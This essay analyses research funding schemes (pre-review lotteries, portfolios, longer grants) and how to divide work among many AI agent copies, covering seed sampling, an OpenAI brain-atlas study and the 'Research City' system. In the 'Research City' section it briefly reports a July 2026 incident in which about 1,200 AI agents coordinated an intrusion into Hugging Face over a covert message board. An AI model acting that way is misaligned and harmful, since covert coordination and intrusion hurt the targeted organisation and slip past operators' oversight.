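*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports that the German scheme, which draws lots before peer review, received 10% more submissions from women and funded 23% more projects led by women. Its estimated cost was 68% lower than that of ordinary peer review. Unusual proposals have a fair chance in the draw, but those drawn must still pass peer review.

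None of these results measures whether topics became more varied. The closest evidence is the opinion of Volkswagen grantees, who agreed in Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* that lotteries help niche subjects, which juries drawn from large disciplines tend to overlook. Lottery winners may be inclined to think well of lotteries. *Measuring Bias, Burden and Conservatism in Research Funding Processes* (2019) found that funders had made only limited efforts to measure conservatism systematically, which helps explain why better evidence is missing. A funder could easily measure the effect on variety by comparing the spread of topics among all applications, those that passed review and those that won.

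### Objections to drawing lots

A plain lottery can fund a proposal that every reviewer thought barely acceptable and reject one that they all thought excellent. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats this as violating a basic principle that a funder who supports a clearly weaker proposal should also support the stronger one. Funders can address this by randomising only among proposals whose scores are too close to separate, as the Swiss do, but the lottery then does less to counter herding because familiar proposals with high scores are funded before the draw begins.

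Wang's results more directly challenge the claim that reviewers can't rank. He studied 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, and asked which selection rule would have picked the ones that were later cited most. He was interested in the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel. Selecting papers with one unusually keen reviewer did about as well as a lottery, within five percentile points of citations. Selecting those with the highest average score did 7.75 points better than that.

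So reviewers' average scores contain information, even about rejected papers. But Wang's lottery drew from every eligible rejection, including weak papers that a quality review would have removed, so its results probably understate how well a partial lottery would do. Citations may also favor the popular topics that a lottery is supposed to move money away from, so a rule that picks highly cited papers could still make crowding worse.

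Researchers and the public may not accept funding lotteries. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* calls it a valid concern that reducing the role of peer review could damage public trust and frustrate researchers who want funders to reward merit. Fang and Casadevall argue, however, that bad luck is easier to bear than being judged inferior. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) supports them, reporting greater acceptance among rejected British Academy applicants. Wang cites a survey in which scientists rejected a pure lottery but accepted a lottery held after peer review.

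The growth in applications at the British Academy also complicates the argument that lotteries reduce wasted effort. If applications nearly double, the average time spent writing each one must fall by almost half before researchers save any time overall.

### Dividing the budget as a portfolio

A lottery leaves the mix of projects to chance, but a funder can also set it deliberately. The simplest way is to reserve a share of the budget for speculative work, which then competes only with other speculative work. The Austrian Science Fund's "1,000 Ideas Programme" announced a related split, with half of its grants to be awarded by lottery and half by peer review. Avin warns that funders often use peer review to fill their high-risk share too, and that the reviewers, despite being given different instructions, may still prefer the safest of the speculative proposals.

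The right share for speculative projects depends on marginal payoffs. If the last safe project the funder supports adds less than the first speculative one it turns down, the speculative share is too small. Nobody knows these payoffs in advance, so a fixed share is partly a way to learn them.

A funder can also choose projects whose outcomes have a low correlation. In finance, if n investments are equally risky and each pair has a correlation of ρ, together they spread risk only as well as

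n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A hundred projects with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about two independent ones by this measure, and a thousand would be no better. Investors want low correlation because it makes returns steadier. For research, the benefit is a better chance that something succeeds when a shared assumption turns out to be false.

Fang and Casadevall argue that a lottery resembles an index fund, which buys the whole market instead of picking shares, and that index investing can reduce herding. But an index fund normally holds more of the companies that other investors already value highly, and a lottery likewise funds topics in proportion to the number of eligible proposals on them. If 80% of the eligible proposals are about gene A, then on average so are 80% of the winners. A lottery therefore tends neither to increase nor to reduce the concentration already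 in the pool.

### Funding people for longer

A researcher who has to show results soon has a good reason to choose a safe topic. Suppose a risky project has a 20% chance each year of producing something worth showing, and a safe one has a 70% chance. The chance of having something to show after three years is 49% for the risky project and 97% for the safe one. After seven years, the figures are 79% and almost 100%. Extending a grant from three years to seven therefore reduces the risky project's disadvantage from 48 percentage points to 21.

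Wang describes a 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso as the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work. The study compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for long periods and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on shorter grants from the National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes investigators produced highly cited papers at a higher rate, and their work changed direction in ways that suggested more exploration.

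However, the institute didn't choose its investigators at random. Its selectors may have recognised promise that publication records don't show, and matching scientists on past success can't correct for that. The appointment also brings money and prestige, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from tolerance for failure. Wang cites evidence that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health penalise researchers who change direction when they apply to renew a grant, which would discourage people from leaving a crowded field.

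Small permanent grants for everyone are another way to give researchers time. In *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, Sakamoto reasons that steady funding could encourage long-term research, and extends Avin's model to compare these grants with lotteries.

Software that makes AI agents drop a research direction after a few poor scores can have the same effect as a short grant. An organisation could guarantee each direction a minimum number of attempts, but that minimum needs a limit. Suppose a speculative direction has a 50% chance of being a dead end, and otherwise each attempt has a 20% chance of success. After three failures, there is a 34% chance that the direction can work. After seven, the chance falls to 17%.

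### What changes when the applicants are copies

The argument about wasted effort matters much less for agents, which can write a proposal in minutes. That speed also makes it easy to fill a lottery with duplicates. Fang and Casadevall allow each researcher one entry per draw, but a thousand copies of a model would have a thousand entries, and most could contain the same idea.

Suppose a hundred agents submit one proposal each. Ninety are about gene A, six about gene B, three about gene C and one about gene D. If the organisation draws ten proposals at random, on average nine will be about gene A. One draw in three will fund only gene A proposals, and the gene D proposal has a 10% chance of being funded. If all hundred proposals were about gene A, even a fair draw would fund only gene A.

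The organisation could instead hold the lottery over directions. It would group the proposals by gene, give each gene an equal chance, and then choose a proposal for the gene drawn. Random choice can spread agents nearly as well as the best division. In the earlier example with twelve agents and three directions, the agents solve 0.93 directions on average when they crowd and 1.42 when they are divided in the best way. They solve 1.36 if each picks a direction at random without knowing what the others pick.

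But those three directions were all worth pursuing. If the list also contained nine worthless ones, twelve agents choosing at random would solve only 0.42, less than half what they achieve by all choosing the best one. A draw over directions therefore needs a quality line even more than a draw over proposals. If a copy of the same model sets that line, it may remove gene D before the draw starts. Reviewers with other sources of information, such as human specialists, could protect a few directions the model rates poorly.

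Drawing lots among research directions, or choosing a portfolio for low correlation, also requires a way to tell whether two proposals are really different. Avin doubts that a funder could measure diversity well enough to select for it. This is harder with agents, because they can rewrite a proposal with almost no effort. If the gene A proposals pass as ten separate directions, gene A gets ten of the thirteen chances, or 77%. This could happen without any intent to cheat if the organisation rewards agents for winning proposals.

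If proposals are compared by embeddings of their full text, rewording can make the same experiment look different. It would be better to compare what each agent commits to doing. Each agent could fill in fixed fields for its question, its materials, what it will measure and which result would prove it wrong. If a single result would prove two proposals wrong, they belong to the same direction, even when one uses a neural network and the other a regression.

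An organisation can also check the groups against results. If directions it counted as separate keep succeeding and failing together, it should merge them before the next draw. This is practical when an experiment takes an hour, but with genes it might take years to discover that two directions were the same.

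## Would a single coordinator remove the problem?

Science funders deal with researchers who choose their own topics and compete for credit. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model can tell each copy what to work on, and no copy loses a prize or a promotion by taking a less promising direction. The company could therefore appoint a planner, either a person or another agent, to divide the work.

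### What a planner adds for twelve agents

In the example with three directions, where an agent's chance of success is 0.20, 0.15 or 0.10, twelve copies that all choose the first direction solve 0.93 directions on average. A planner that knows these probabilities assigns 5, 4 and 3 agents, which raises the average to

(1 − 0.80⁵) + (1 − 0.85⁴) + (1 − 0.90³) = 0.67 + 0.48 + 0.27 = 1.42.

The copies can get most of this gain without a planner. They all have the same estimates, so each can work out the best division for itself and then draw a direction at random, with probabilities 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. The chance that a given agent draws the first direction and solves it is 5/12 × 0.20 = 0.083. For the other two directions it is 0.05 and 0.025. The expected number solved is then

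(1 − 0.917¹²) + (1 − 0.95¹²) + (1 − 0.975¹²) = 0.65 + 0.46 + 0.26 = 1.37.

Random draws achieve about nine-tenths of the planner's improvement, although the agents never communicate. They fall short because the number of agents that draw each direction varies. About one time in thirty, for example, nobody draws the third direction.

The planner has a bigger advantage when one agent per direction is enough. If twelve agents face twelve equally valuable directions that are all certain to succeed, a planner gets all twelve solved, while agents choosing at random solve 7.8 on average. But numbering the agents would work just as well, with agent 1 taking the first direction on the list, agent 2 the second, and so on. Copies with the same information therefore hardly need a coordinator if they have a way to tell themselves apart. Numbering fails once they have read different things and their lists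 no longer match.

### Seed sampling

These calculations cover one round in which the agents already know the success probabilities. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) studied agents that have to learn as they go. The agents start with the same prior and share all their data immediately, so they always have the same *posterior*, the probabilities they assign after taking the evidence into account. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy argue that these agents explore efficiently only if they respond to new data (adaptivity), carry through plans that take several steps (commitment) and divide up what there is to learn (diversity).

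Their method is *seed sampling*. Each agent draws random numbers, called its seed, at the start and keeps them. The seed and the current posterior together determine one version of the world that is plausible given the evidence, and the agent acts as if that version were true.

Suppose the shared posterior gives gene A a 40% chance of causing a disease, gene B 30%, gene C 20% and gene D 10%. A simple scheme in the spirit of seed sampling has each agent draw one number E_i per gene from an exponential distribution, and work on the gene with the smallest value of

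E_i / P_i,

where P_i is the gene's current probability. An agent then picks each gene with exactly that gene's probability. If an experiment rules out gene A, the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. The agents on B, C and D stay where they are, because the order of their remaining ratios hasn't changed. Only the agents on A move, and on average half go to B, a third to C and a sixth to D.

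Dimakopoulou and Van Roy compared seed sampling with two simpler methods in simulations. In one, agents make a fresh draw at every step, which gives variety but doesn't commit an agent to a course of action. When these agents started in the middle of a line of 100 points, with a large reward at one end and a large penalty at the other, they kept turning round and ran out of time before reaching either end. Adding more agents didn't help.

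The other method always acts on the most favourable version of the world that the data allow. It isn't random, so agents with the same data make the same choice, as in the crowding argument. In a test with ten routes, where agents saw a route's reward only at the end, this method needed 100,000 agents to match the average performance of seed sampling with 100. Fresh draws did as well as seed sampling in this test because agents couldn't switch routes partway.

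In a third test, 10,000 agents looked for the best ten-step path through a random network. Compared with seed sampling, the total shortfall from the best possible reward was 49.9% higher with the non-random method, which makes all agents think alike, and 191% higher with fresh draws, which make agents keep changing their minds.

*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2018) extends the approach to larger problems. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that seed sampling assumes every agent faces an identical problem. That assumption is reasonable for copies working on one disease, but not for copies working for different users.

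Seed sampling spreads agents out only as far as they are uncertain. In the example with three directions, the agents know the success probabilities, so all twelve would take the first direction whatever their seeds. They would still need the planner's division or the weighted draw to allow for diminishing returns.

It also depends on the posterior being right. In the test with ten routes, the simulated rewards came from the distribution the agents assumed. A language model has no explicit posterior to draw from, and the probabilities it gives may reflect raters' preferences as well as the evidence. With the sharpened probabilities from the earlier example, twelve agents would usually leave gene D untested.

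### OpenAI's brain-cell study

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes a project that divided the work in advance. OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research ran the agents in parallel on data from an atlas of the mouse brain. To make the atlas, Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues (*Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, 2026) studied the loss of 1,947 disease-associated genes by measuring its effects in more than 7.7 million cells.

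Each agent took one genetic change, examined how the cells responded and searched the literature for an explanation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. The researchers then combined the findings into a "reasoning atlas". EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 agents, which fits one agent per gene. The researchers estimated that a person would need several months to a year to do the same work, but they didn't time anyone doing it.

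One lead concerned DCTN1, a gene associated with a rare disease that can cause Parkinson-like symptoms. Disrupting it coincided with more activity in the genes that produce cholesterol, and the agents linked this to earlier research on how cells transport cholesterol. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis in the laboratory.

Biologists compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. They preferred the divided agents' reports in 75% of judgments and the single agent's in 16.7%, and the rest were ties. With the largest workload, the divided agents cited more than 700 references, compared with 11 for the single agent.

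This is good evidence for splitting up a large job, but weaker evidence for a planner. The single agent had to cover everything, so it would probably have cited fewer papers however well it chose. A test of coordination would give the same data to 2,000 agents that each pick their own gene. The biologists' ratings also measure preference, not accuracy. IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* lists novelty and the strength of the supporting evidence among the qualities they judged.

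More importantly, the experimenters had chosen the project's 1,947 genes before any agent started, and there were enough agents to cover every one. Nobody then had to decide which genes deserved attention, the decision that produces crowding.

The problem could return later in the project. Even when no two agents can take the same gene, they can propose the mechanism their shared prior favours for many different genes. Laboratories also can't test every lead, so someone has to rank them. If a copy of the same model does the ranking, the same prior will again determine which leads get the expensive work.

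### Directions that the planner leaves out

Suppose each agent would have a 0.20 chance of success on a fourth direction, the same as on the first. The planner runs on the same model as the agents and wrongly estimates this chance as zero. It assigns 5, 4, 3 and 0 agents to the four directions, and the expected total stays at 1.42. A planner with the correct estimate would assign 4, 3, 1 and 4, for an expected total of 1.67.

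The ignorant planner still removes the crowding, because the marginal payoffs are nearly equal across the directions it knows about. But the homogenization remains. Choosing directions at random doesn't help, because a direction with zero probability is never drawn. Updating on evidence doesn't help either, because a prior of zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

Unlike that formula, a language model agent can read an unexpected result and propose an explanation that nobody had listed. A planner that collects unexpected results from the first round could therefore add directions for the second, if the experiments on genes A, B and C happen to point to gene D.

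Otherwise the new direction has to come from somewhere else, and trying it may sacrifice little. In the 5, 4, 3 division, the third agent on the third direction adds only 0.081. Moving that agent to an equally valuable direction suggested by a human specialist is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success there is above about 8%. The planner shouldn't use its own estimate of that chance, though, because it left the direction out on the basis of that estimate.

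### Is the necessary knowledge dispersed?

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, object to planners for another reason. A planner has to know in advance which questions will be productive, and they argue that this is largely unknown and that what is known is dispersed. They cite Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) and Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) in support.

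The objection is much weaker for copies of a model that haven't started work. Human researchers each know things that a director doesn't, such as which technique keeps failing in their laboratory. If the planner runs on the same model as twelve fresh copies and has read the same documents, they know nothing that it doesn't, so consulting them would add only some random variation.

The copies' knowledge starts to differ once they run experiments. One copy learns that an assay is unreliable, while another sees an odd reading in a control sample. Copies can hand over their complete records, which people can't do, but somebody has to read them. If each of the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running in August wrote one page of notes an hour, a planner would receive 30,000 pages an hour. It could have other copies summarise the notes, but they might leave out whatever the model rates as unimportant,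 including the odd reading that would have led to gene D.

Dispersed knowledge is a poor argument against assigning the first round of work centrally, but a better one against letting the planner make every later decision. An agent whose assay on a gene has just failed can probably judge better than the planner what to try next on that gene. Pooling knowledge also doesn't help when the only way to learn whether a direction works is to try it, because neither the planner nor the agents know yet.

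### Several planners

Rival companies and states don't share a planner. Suppose several companies own the twelve agents between them and run similar models, so they all have the same estimates. Each company divides its own agents in the best way but ignores the other companies' agents.

| Companies | Agents per company | Each company's division | All twelve agents | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
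| 1 | 12 | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 6 | 3, 3, 0 | 6, 6, 0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 3, 0 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 12, 0, 0 | 0.93 |

With six companies of two agents each, planning achieves nothing, because all six put both agents on the first direction, which is the best choice for each company. But two companies lose only about 4% compared with a single company. If they had twelve agents each, they would lose 2%, because each would be large enough to cover all three directions.

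Crowding between a few very large owners may therefore be a smaller problem than crowding among thousands of small ones that use the same model. But the calculation leaves out secrecy. A company that abandons a dead end without publishing leaves its rivals to explore it too, and a national programme may have even less reason to reveal its failures. Rivals that expect to share credit would spread out somewhat more than in the table, as the self-interested agents in the earlier example did.

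### Research City

Asaria and colleagues propose something between a planner and a swarm. They assume that a large population of agents will become organised whether or not anyone designs the organisation. Their example is the July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a covert message board to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face. Within days, one agent had taken on a key role in assigning tasks, and the work had split into separate streams. A swarm may therefore acquire a coordinator that nobody chose, with aims its operators never intended.

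Their alternative borrows the institutions of human science. They have built a version called Research City, in which about ten thousand agents have done research. A few hundred of these are principal investigators, persistent agents that belong to labs and keep a record of their past work. They compete for computing time in four steps:

1. A human, called the mayor, issues a call with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which labs receive it.
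2. Each principal investigator in those labs writes a proposal, or declines and explains why the work isn't worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal independently. One asks whether the method supports the claim, one whether the work is worth its cost and one whether it is a bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants, and any unspent money returns to the common pool.

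In Research City, a funded investigator directs around a hundred agents, which work through set stages once the question is fixed. Research City therefore uses central direction within projects but not between them.

Variety is supposed to come from differences in role, and the mayor sets the mix. Maverick investigators propose high-variance work, followers extend directions that already show results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute others' findings. Asaria and colleagues also want to stop early winners from collecting all the later grants. If the judges can see an investigator's reputation, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding line. They haven't settled how wide a band of proposals should enter the lottery, and a narrow one would leave most of the ranking untouched, as the Swiss lottery does.

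The mayor first directed the labs to improve the pretraining of language models, without specifying a technique or hypothesis. After reading the literature, the labs converged on proposals to study *growth*, which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. They converged even though they had different mandates, roles and appetites for risk.

The funding process probably strengthened the convergence. The mayor wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers, so the calls narrowed as the work did. When the mayor issued a call that named no direction, labs proposed topics unrelated to growth. The labs may have been right to concentrate on growth if it is the best available technique, but the experiment can't show that because nobody funded a comparable effort on the alternatives.

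Another hint is that the judge of boldness scored the same proposals about twelve points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues say that either bold proposals are scarce or this judge is too harsh. Harshness alone would matter little, because taking twelve points off every proposal leaves the ranking unchanged. A shortage of bold proposals would be more serious, because a funding rule can only select from the proposals submitted.

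### The 30% result

Research City's best-known result is one lab's claim that growing a large model from a small one reaches the same quality with about 30% less computing. An early paper had found only a small gain and left open whether the computing used to train the small model should count against the budget. A different lab then rebuilt the whole training process and counted that computing in the grown model's budget. It reported that the grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17% lower than that of a model trained from scratch. The 30% figure is this gap converted into computing saved.

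The lab ran each version three times, and the gap was nearly a hundred times the spread among the runs from scratch. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but a flaw in the lab's setup would affect all the runs alike. Several other labs tested the claim without exchanging messages, and they still disagree about the answer. Nobody outside the system has reviewed the papers.

Asaria and colleagues suggest that a planner would have needed to spot the accounting problem beforehand, while their system only had to fund a proposal that identified it. But the early paper had already raised the accounting question, so a planner that read it could have assigned someone to answer it. Asaria and colleagues present their idea as a hypothesis and say they have not yet compared Research City with a swarm or a planner given the same computing budget. Without that comparison, the result shows that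 the institutions can run at scale, but not that they find more than a simpler arrangement would.

Keeping labs independent also proved difficult. In one project, an agent looked through the jobs on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited its numbers. The rules against contact between labs didn't cover the machines they all used. If a lab meant to check a result made the same mistake, its agreement would not be independent evidence.

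Another weakness is that proposals take little effort to write, and one small call drew nearly a hundred. Asaria and colleagues are considering an application cost, a limit on proposals per lab, or a quick first review, but any of these could discourage unusual proposals as well as careless ones.

### Paying for results afterwards

Research City commits computing before anyone knows whether a project will work. As Asaria and colleagues describe it, *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes rewarding agents afterward, both for their own results and for successfully reproducing other agents' results. Agents post their work on a shared blackboard, and software adjusts the reward rule.

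Rewarding results afterwards relies less on judges' predictions than awarding grants does. An agent that pursued gene D against the general opinion would earn a reward if D turned out to be right, whereas a panel that shared the general opinion would have refused it a grant. But an agent still has to try gene D first, and copies that all expect the highest reward from gene A won't do so unless that reward falls as more of them choose A. Duplicated attempts also use up computing before any result is rewarded, while a panel can turn down the second of two identical proposals before it uses much computing.
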